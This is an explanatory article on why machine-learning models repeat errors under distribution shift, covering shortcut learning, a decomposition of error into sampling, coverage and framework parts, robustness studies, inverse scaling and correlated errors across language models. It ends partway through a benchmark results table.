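# Why machine-learning systems repeat the same errors despite more training data

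## Errors that more data removes and errors that it leaves

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing the rule. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, called the training data. They then run a procedure, called training, that adjusts a mathematical function until its output matches the marks. The adjusted function is called the model. The filter is useful only if it also correctly sorts messages that were not in the training data.

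A message classifier will make mistakes on new messages, and the usual remedy is to collect more training examples. This often works, for reasons that statistical theory explains, but whether it does depends on the cause of the error. Some errors return in every later version of a system, even when it is trained on many times more data. For example, a pneumonia detector that works at the hospitals that supplied its X-rays but fails at a new hospital may barely improve there with another hundred thousand scans from the original hospitals.

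### What training minimizes

Each training example pairs an input x, such as the pixels of a scan, with the right answer y, which the field calls the label. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake; for numerical predictions it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the answer. Training searches a family of candidate functions for the one with the lowest average loss on the examples. For n examples, Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write this average as

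Eₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and call it the empirical risk. What the engineers would like to minimize is the expected risk, the average loss over everything the source of the examples could produce. They have only n examples and cannot compute it, so they minimize the empirical risk and hope that the expected risk falls too.

A function flexible enough to memorize its examples can score perfectly on them and badly on other data, which is called overfitting. To catch it, engineers set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure the error on the held-out part. A random split gives both parts the same statistical make-up, so the held-out error is a fair estimate of the expected risk for data from the same source, called in-distribution data. It reveals very little about performance on data from a different source, called out-of-distribution data, because several quite different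 rules can earn the same held-out score and still perform differently there.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem. A small neural network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The held-out pictures had the same layout, so all three rules did well on them too. When the objects were placed elsewhere in the picture, the network fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify by position.

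*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the same problem at a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. More images from the engine would not have helped, because they would have had the same texture.

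### Shortcuts

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which does simple calculations on the numbers from the layer before to produce new ones. These new numbers are the network's internal features. Together they make up its representation of the input, and the network's answer can depend only on the information this representation keeps. One feature might track the outline of an object, another its texture, and another a marker in the corner of a scan.

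The core feature is the property that determines the right answer, such as the shape of the star. A spurious correlation is a link between some other cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a rule based on such a cue, so it scores well on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate let it make reasonably good predictions while using little information about the lungs.

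Whether more data removes a spurious correlation depends partly on where the correlation comes from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that careless collection creates. Its running example is a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. If only the waterbird pictures happen to have a photographer's signature, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected, and a better sample would lack it. But waterbirds do spend more time near water, so even a perfectly random sample of all the bird photographs in the world would contain a link between background and label, and so would a larger one. To weaken that link, someone has to deliberately collect photographs of waterbirds on land.

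This is why adding more data has done little to fix these errors. Geirhos and colleagues point out that opportunities for shortcuts remain even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes the same point about models that read chest X-rays, and adds that less biased and more accurately annotated data can help.

The cues can also be hard to list in advance. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes models that predicted, from knee X-rays alone, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knees hold no such information, and the models instead used differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the models picked up others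 they had previously ignored. Accuracy figures don't always expose the problem either. *Mask of Truth* tested which parts of medical images models need by covering parts up. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but none for glaucoma detection, even though those models could rely on irrelevant regions.

The data in the star-and-moon experiment do not favor position over shape. The network's preference for position comes from inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the network's architecture, the loss function, the optimization method and the training data. Their network connected every pixel to every unit in its next layer, which makes position easy to use. They note that a convolutional network would have blocked the position rule because it applies the same small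 filter everywhere in the image.

### Distribution shift

A shortcut does visible damage only under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Statisticians describe the data by a joint probability P(x, y), the probability that a given input x and label y occur together, and classify shifts by which part of it changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the standard definitions.

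- Covariate shift: the inputs P(x) change, while the right answer for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. An example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and goes to work at night.
- Label shift: the frequency of the answers P(y) changes, while the inputs that go with each answer, P(x|y), stay the same. A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change.
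- Concept shift: the right answer for a given input, P(y|x), changes, while the inputs stay the same. The customary word for a soft drink differs between regions of the United States.

Real shifts are rarely pure covariate shift or pure label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that assuming either one alone is too narrow for common tasks, and studies shifts that combine the two. In a messy case from the textbook chapter, a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men used students as its healthy controls because blood from healthy older men was hard to get. A model could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, but it would have been of little use on real patients.

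However, any method that copes with a shift in the data must assume that something stays fixed. In the chapter's example, every picture stays the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" swap places. Nobody could detect the swap from the unlabeled pictures alone.

### Sampling, coverage and framework

Developers can reduce a model's errors on new data by adding more examples like those already in the training data, adding kinds of examples that are missing from it, or changing the learning setup. Each remedy removes a different part of the error.

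Sampling error is the part of a model's error that falls when more examples come from the same source. It exists because any finite collection is a little unrepresentative by chance. Textbooks call it estimation error and define it as the difference in performance between the function that does best on the available examples and the function in the same family that would do best on the whole source. According to Bottou and Bousquet, it usually falls at a rate between 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it usually takes two to four times as many examples.

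Adding more of the same data doesn't reduce coverage error, but adding the missing kinds of cases does. The textbook chapter mentions a face detector that passed every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the image; the training set had no such pictures. If close-ups had been rare but present, the engineers could have given them more weight. The standard correction for covariate shift multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. When the training probability is zero, the ratio is infinite and there are no examples to reweight.

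*Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (2026) measures coverage error in models that estimate a property of the early universe from simulated data. The data come from several simulators. On simulators absent from training, the mean squared error averaged 0.32 for models trained on one simulator, 0.17 for two and 0.13 for three. Two of the simulators were so alike that a model trained on either did well on the other, so training on both would presumably have helped little more than training on one. Longer training does not always make up for a lack of variety. In experiments on language models, *Facts in Stats* (2025) found that when the templates in the training text varied very little, some template structures left a weakness on out-of-distribution text that further training did not repair, however long it continued.

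Framework-level error is the error that remains after both remedies. The framework is everything that training takes as given: the encoding of the input, the class of models, the objective and the training procedure. "Framework-level error" is a working label, and the closest standard term is approximation error, the gap between the best function in the chosen family and the best possible function. Bottou and Bousquet add optimization error, which occurs when the search stops before it reaches the best fit. Framework-level error is broader than both. If the encoding discards something the answer depends on, even the best possible function of the remaining inputs will make errors. Approximation error doesn't include these errors because it is measured against that function.

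The textbook split of error has no category for coverage error because it assumes that the training data and the data the system is used on come from the same source.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption and reach a division similar to the three-way one. Their example model predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. They divide such a drop in accuracy into three parts. Maryland may have more people of a kind that was already hard to predict in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the old data may be enough. It may have kinds of people that the West Virginia data rarely or never included, which calls for a survey of those groups. Or the same kind of person may have different chances of having a job in the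 two states, for which they suggest either collecting new labeled data from Maryland or adding input variables that account for the difference.

The first two parts are coverage problems. The last can be either a coverage problem or a framework-level error. It is a framework-level error if the model gets Maryland data but no input that distinguishes the states, because the model can then only learn a compromise between them.

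### A straight line and a parabola

The three errors can be separated exactly in a simple example. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line fitted to minimize the mean squared error.

With unlimited data, the best slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. The covariance is 1/4 − (1/2)(1/3) = 1/12 and the variance is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must pass through the averages of x and y, which are 1/2 and 1/3, so the intercept is −1/6 and the line is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error on the interval is 1/180, or about 0.0056, and more data from the same interval cannot lower it. A typical miss is about 0.07, which many users would accept.

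The same model does much worse on inputs between 0 and 3. At x = 3 the line gives 2.83, but the right answer is 9. The mean squared error over this wider interval is about 6.23, more than a thousand times the error on the original range. Refitting on data from the whole interval gives y = 3x − 1.5 and reduces the error to 0.45, the lowest any straight line can reach. Adding x² as a second input lets the model represent the true rule, which reduces the error to zero.

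| Training data | Fitted rule | Error on 0 to 1 | Error on 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two examples, at x = 0 and x = 0.5 | y = 0.5x | 0.033 | 10.2 |
| Unlimited, from 0 to 1 | y = x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 6.23 |
| Unlimited, from 0 to 3 | y = 3x − 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Three or more examples, with x² as an input | y = x² | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the error on the wide interval is 10.2. Of this, 3.97 is sampling error, which comes from the tiny sample and which unlimited data from the narrow interval would remove. Another 5.78 is coverage error, and the remaining 0.45 is framework error.

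More data from the same source can increase a model's error when the model is used on data from a different source. Two examples at x = 0.9 and x = 1 give the line y = 1.9x − 0.9, which happens to be steep, and its error on the wide interval is only 2.46. More data from the narrow interval would pull that line toward y = x − 1/6 and raise the error on the wide interval to 6.23.

Wider coverage can also make some errors larger. The refitted line is far better on the whole interval, but its error between 0 and 1 rose from 0.0056 to 0.45, because a line has only two numbers to adjust and cannot fit both ranges well. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a general result of this kind for yes-or-no classification. Apart from a term that shrinks as the sample grows, the error on a new source is at most the error on the old source, plus a measure of how far the inputs of the two sources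 differ, plus the lowest combined error that any single rule in the family achieves on the two. Making the inputs more alike therefore may not be enough if no rule in the family does well on both sources.

The x² input removed both the last 0.45 and the coverage error. It needed no examples beyond x = 1, because three different points are enough to determine the parabola. This worked only because the guess about the true curve's shape was right. If the curve had followed x² up to x = 1 and then stayed flat, the parabola would have given 9 at x = 3, where the right answer was 1, and the line's 2.83 would have been much closer. The three-way split therefore helps identify which remedies would work in a given case, but an error can have more than one remedy.

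### What changes with large neural networks

The parabola example can mislead in one respect. A straight line cannot bend, whereas a large neural network can bend in almost any way. Geirhos and colleagues note that deep networks can in theory approximate any function, given potentially infinite capacity, so approximation error in the textbook sense is often a minor matter for them. (The theory of learning with the wrong class of models still applies where the architecture or the encoding really does rule out the right answer.)

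But training may not pick the right function even when the family contains it. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) calls this algorithmic error and defines it as the gap between the function that a training method would choose if it had the whole distribution and the best function in the family. This term does not cover the star-and-moon failure. The position rule and the shape rule both make no errors on the training source, so the gap between them is zero there, and they differ only on other pictures. The same problem arises when a flexible network is fitted to the parabola x² between 0 and 1. Countless curves agree with x² on that interval but differ beyond it, so data from the interval fit them all equally well.

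For large networks, then, the main questions are which rule training finds among those that fit the data, and how much that choice changes with wider data, another encoding or another training procedure. Two more are whether the model uses the information in its representation, and whether later training or the system itself can revise what it learned first.

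## How errors on new data change as models improve on familiar data

If one pneumonia detector fails at a new hospital, researchers can't tell much from that about whether a better detector would also fail there. To find out, they test many models built for the same task on both familiar data and data from another source, then compare each model's two scores.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models in 213 conditions, including ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Some conditions were synthetic shifts, made by altering existing pictures, for example by adding noise or fog. Others were natural shifts, which use unaltered pictures from another source. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had built by repeating ImageNet's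 original collection procedure. People do about equally well on the old and new pictures, but all 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness, did worse on the new ones. Their ranking hardly changed, and a model's accuracy on the old pictures predicted its accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly.

Researchers usually show this with a scatter plot in which each dot is a model, with accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and accuracy on new data on the vertical axis. A model equally accurate on both would sit on the diagonal. The standard models fell along a straight line below it.

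Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbors to large neural networks. R², the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, with an R² of 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models that were not.

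The lines are straight only when accuracy is plotted on a stretched scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a relation that is straight in the middle of the range has to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2.

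Suppose that on this scale every model scores half a unit lower on new data. A model with 84.1% accuracy on familiar data then gets 69.1% on new data, and a model with 97.7% gets 93.3%. The second model is more accurate on both, and its accuracy falls by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the first. But moving to new data roughly doubles the first model's error rate and roughly triples the second's, so the shift accounts for a larger share of the better model's errors on new data.

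In the 2021 work, Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, using between 1% and 80% of the training set. Models trained on less data did worse on both the familiar test and the new one, and all of them fell on the same line as models trained on the full set. Because the subsets came from one source, the experiment isolates the effect of adding data from that source. More data reduces sampling error, which moves a model up the line, but it does not move the line closer to the diagonal. Training longer or changing the model's size also moved models along the line without shifting it.

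### Effective robustness

The line also gives a baseline for judging whether a training technique makes a model more robust or only more accurate. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on familiar data to 75% on new data, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the new data, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

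To separate the two qualities, they fit a curve β to the standard models, so that β(x) is the accuracy on new data that a standard model with familiar accuracy x would be expected to have. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on familiar data and acc₂ is accuracy on new data. On the plot, this is the model's height above the line. If standard models with 80% on familiar data usually get 70% on new data, the first model in the example has an effective robustness of 5 points.

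The collection included 86 models built with techniques meant to increase robustness. On natural shifts, most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness. The main exceptions were some models trained on much larger and more varied datasets. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. These gains closed only a small part of the gap.

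More data did not always help. Two models were trained on the same 300 million Google images. On new data, one scored 1.1 points above the accuracy expected from its results on familiar data, while the other scored 0.23 points below. The models also differed in architecture and training method, so comparing them cannot show how much the images contributed.

High effective robustness can also come with low accuracy. Some networks were trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture. On a test that scored networks on the frame they handled worst among several neighboring video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points above the line. But among networks of one common design, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

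### When better models do worse on new data

Models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on new data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Researchers often take this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. If models improved on familiar data by using more shortcuts, they should do worse on data where the shortcuts fail.

The 2021 experiments already contained an exception, in which accuracy on familiar data was a very poor guide to accuracy on new data. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect whether an image contains tumor tissue. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

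In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues examined the same images and found a stronger exception. Within groups of closely related models, higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals often went with lower accuracy at the new one. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, kept each network's internal features fixed, and retrained its last layer many times, for one to ten passes through the data. The decline at the new hospital was small with ordinary training but became obvious when they added a penalty that pushed the retrained layers to rely on different features from one another, which produced a much wider range of models.

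This explains how earlier comparisons could miss the pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band and the downward slopes were no longer visible. Many comparisons also keep only the model version that scores best on familiar data, which discards any version that scores lower there but better on new data. With more conventional training, inverse patterns appeared to some extent in four of five other datasets. In one of the four, the waterbird task, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data often peaked at different stages of training.

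A linear model can provably lower its error on familiar data while raising it on new data. Suppose the right answer is y = x + e, where x is a core feature and e is random variation with variance 1. A model that uses only x has a mean squared error of 1 in every source. A second, spurious feature s equals y plus noise. In the training source the noise has variance 1, and the best prediction is the average of x and s, which halves the error to 0.5. In a new source the noise has variance 9, and the same rule has an error of 2.5. More data from the training source would not change the rule, because averaging is best there.

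The task does not make the inverse pattern inevitable. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods on Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge about the task, beat their models on both familiar and new hospitals. They also say it is hard to estimate how common inverse patterns are. They examined only one dataset closely, and most of the models they tested on it shared fixed features.

### Searching inside the new data

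Even when models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data overall, they may do worse on some of the new examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such examples.

They trained hundreds or thousands of models on the same source and measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from that source. They then recorded whether each model was right on each example from the new source. For a chosen number S, they searched for the S new examples on which the models' accuracy had the lowest correlation with their accuracy on the held-out data. Correlation ranges from 1, when two scores rise together in a straight line, to −1, when one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

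There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimize

corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strongly it does so. For each new source, the table lists the largest subset on which Salaudeen and colleagues counted the correlation as inverse, meaning about −0.3 or lower. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, so a few extreme models affect it less.

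| New source | Examples in subset | Share of new data | Correlation, all new data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects in another photo collection | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
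| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photos from a new location | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The rank correlations weaken two of the seven results. They are positive for hospital 5 and the sketches, so a minority of extreme models may be responsible for the inverse correlations there. The results for X-rays, comments, photographs and wildlife are better supported.

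A more basic objection is that this kind of search may create the pattern it finds. Suppose model A is right on 80 of 100 examples and model B on 70. Both are right on 60, A alone on 20, B alone on 10, and neither on the last 10. If we remove the 20 that only A got right, B leads by 70 to 60 on the remaining 80. Anyone could do this with any two models that sometimes disagree, even if they disagreed purely by chance.

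To guard against chance, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using one group of models and calculated the final correlations with another. The inverse correlation for X-rays remained, though with a different strength, when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation, and subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong usually showed a correlation near zero, at least when the subsets were small. Chance disagreements and the general difficulty of the examples therefore cannot explain the main results.

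But the split covers only the models, so the final correlations use the same examples as the search. Models trained on data from the same source may respond to particular images in the same odd ways, so new models could repeat the pattern even if the chosen images had nothing else in common. A stronger test would be to describe the subset, collect new images that fit the description, and check whether better models do worse on those too. The descriptions available so far are weak. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images showed one category of condition affecting the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the new data. When the researchers asked AI models to describe how the selected images in other datasets differed, the results were inconsistent.

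The correlations show that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse on subsets making up 6–75 percent of the new data. This is a weaker claim than the one Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, made to Jarvis (2026) in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". With a correlation of −0.46, the best average model could easily rank somewhere in the middle on those subsets.

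The pattern also depends on how the models were made. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from both images and text, without training them on any of these sources. The models' accuracies on the familiar data and the selected examples rose together, with correlations of at least 0.62 on the five image datasets reported. This does not show that the models avoid shortcuts, because both sets may have been new to them or both may have been in their training data.

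### Larger models that do worse on particular tasks

Developers usually release vision-language models in families of several sizes, and the largest usually has the best average score. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for types of question on which a larger model does worse than a smaller one, a pattern called inverse scaling. They ran 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks.

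The researchers compared each pair of models in a family on each type of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), the type had at least 20 questions and the smaller model answered at least 5 more of them correctly than the larger one did. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons.

Some larger models score far below smaller ones in the same family. On jigsaw puzzles made from images, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 84% right, while the one with 30 billion got 60%. In the Molmo 2 family, the 4-billion model got 79.3% and the 8-billion model 58.7%. Thirteen types of question showed this inverse scaling in at least three families, which suggests that something about these tasks contributes to it.

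Many of the smaller cases could be noise. If two equally good models disagree on 20 questions, the smaller model will lead by at least 5 about 13% of the time by chance. Saxena and colleagues report that 133 of the 375 cases pass the usual 5% significance test, before correcting for the thousands of comparisons they were picked from.

"Larger" is also ambiguous, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each input. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model uses about 3 billion, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model it lost to. Excluding such models reduces the count to 193 cases, so they account for only part of the pattern.

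A more serious problem is that public models of different sizes, even within a family, may differ in their training data, their component for reading images, or their later training. Larger models may also have seen more of the benchmark questions. Comparing these models therefore cannot show whether size, data or recipe caused a decline. Saxena and colleagues point out that isolating size would require training several sizes with the same recipe.

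The results suggest that increasing model size does not steadily reduce accuracy. The smallest model in a family beat the largest by 5 or more in only 9 of 666 comparisons. More often, accuracy rose and fell as size increased. On 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, the accuracy of the InternVL3.5 models rose from 27.6% at the smallest size to 62.1% at the second largest, then fell back to 27.6% at the largest. Such jumps look more like accidents of particular releases than a trend.

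Some of the errors also depended on how the models had to answer. The original test required an immediate answer. When the researchers told both models to reason step by step, the larger one recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost. But 96 of the 375 cases remained, and some of the others disappeared because the smaller model got worse.

### Average reliability and the worst classes

Larger models can also improve on average while a similar share of classes remains unreliable. Sharma and Dutta (2026) measured this in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* with a statistical quantity called coverage. The term "coverage error" uses "coverage" in an unrelated sense, to mean how many kinds of cases the training data contain.

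Here, a model gives a set of possible labels, such as "husky or malamute", instead of a single answer. Coverage is the share of pictures whose set includes the right label. In conformal prediction, the main version of this method, the model adds labels to the set from most to least probable, up to a cutoff. Engineers use labeled pictures to choose a cutoff at which the set includes the right label about 90% of the time. Coverage then averages about 90% on new pictures from the same source, but this rate may not hold for each class or for pictures from other sources.

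Sharma and Dutta set the cutoff on ImageNet photographs and applied it to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches for each of 1,000 classes. Average coverage fell only to about 86%, but coverage was below 70% for 10 to 12% of classes and zero for the worst. They chose 70% as the floor because a method that truly covered 90% of each class would almost never fall below it by chance with 50 sketches.

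Across three sizes in each model family, accuracy on the sketches rose from 48% to 61% in CLIP, from 56% to 67% in OpenCLIP and from 66% to 73% in SigLIP. Average coverage stayed between 85% and 87%, and the share of classes below the floor stayed between 10% and 13%.

The larger models may still have been better on the difficult classes. The engineers choose a new cutoff for each model to reach 90% on photographs, so a better model can meet the target with fewer labels. In the CLIP family, the average set for a sketch shrank from 26.7 labels with the smaller model to 15.2 with the larger one. If the larger model had been allowed sets as long as the smaller one's, it would probably have covered more of the difficult classes. The result shows that recalibrating a larger model in the usual way does not make its guarantee more even across classes. Each family had only one model per size, so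 the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the models.

The failing classes were also hard to identify in advance. For the smallest CLIP model, Sharma and Dutta found that a class's coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs, compared with 0.70 for its accuracy on sketches. Using labeled sketches to choose a separate cutoff for each class raised the worst class's coverage from zero to 75%, while using labeled photographs left it at zero.

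## Mistakes shared by models from different makers

Larger models in several of the families that Saxena and colleagues tested had trouble with some types of question. Models from different companies may also fail on the same individual questions and give the same wrong answers. If they do, the cause is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and users cannot count on one company's model to catch the errors of another's.

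### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong on about 4 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). If each picks at random among the three wrong options, they will pick the same one on about a third of those, or 1.3 questions. Real models can exceed these chance rates by failing together on more than 4 questions, by choosing the same wrong option more than a third of the time when they do, or both.

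Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two in a single score:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1). In the example this is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If the two models actually gave the same answer to 80 of the 100 questions, κ would be about 0.42. A score of 0 means that they agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

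This baseline treats all wrong options as equally tempting, which they rarely are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore uses a stricter one. For each pair among its 38 models, it estimates from the other 36 how often two wrong answers to a given question match. Models can also make matching errors because of habits unrelated to the question. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looks for common patterns in the errors of 24 models and finds that the largest, apart from overall skill, is a preference for certain answer letters, which comes mainly from one small model.

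Baselines of this kind do not correct for mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared large language models' answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choice. On the other, with 71 models and four-option questions, such pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for random choice.

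Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture, but on the larger leaderboard a shared company added only 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture only 7.6. The predicted agreement for an otherwise average pair that shared neither was still about 40%. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues also found that average κ rose with accuracy across 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group, so that a company's near-copies could not inflate the result.

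Part of this trend could come from the test questions, because as models improve, the questions that two of them still miss are increasingly the hard, misleading or wrongly marked ones. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity between models on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty as the main cause but does not rule out wrong answer keys.

Work from 2026 looks at larger groups of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, the group carries about as much information as

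k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. On the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

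*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%, so the whole group fails together more often than the pairwise figures suggest. But the excess is only about nine problems, and a few faulty answer keys could account for much of it.

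### Humanity's First Exam

Models may fail together on leaderboard questions because the questions are too hard for all of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, instead presents 544 prompts that people find easy. The prompts, some with an image, test basic skills such as counting objects, reading a sign or following a rule.

The team started with new prompts that each tested one skill. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to judge it easy to explain, solvable with common sense, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The team then wrote four variants of each prompt, changing details such as names, word order or layout but not the skill or difficulty. Each variant also had to produce at least one failure,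 this time on an expanded panel of seven models.

Four people answered each original prompt without a calculator, web search or AI. The team dropped 64 families of prompts because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original. They removed another 115 after checking for ambiguity and mistakes, then cut one variant from each remaining family. This left 136 families of four prompts. Individuals answered the remaining originals correctly 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute. Removing families raised this figure from 80.3%. No one measured how well people do on the variants.

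Eighteen models from the same three companies then answered every prompt six times. The ordinary score is the share of single answers that are right. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers in all. If one of the six answers to a prompt is wrong, only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers avoid it, so a single wrong answer cuts the family's strict score to a third.

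The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average strict score was 85.8%. The table shows these five along with the best Anthropic model and the lowest-scoring model. The last two columns give strict scores for two kinds of task.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | Mathematics and rule-following | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
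| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
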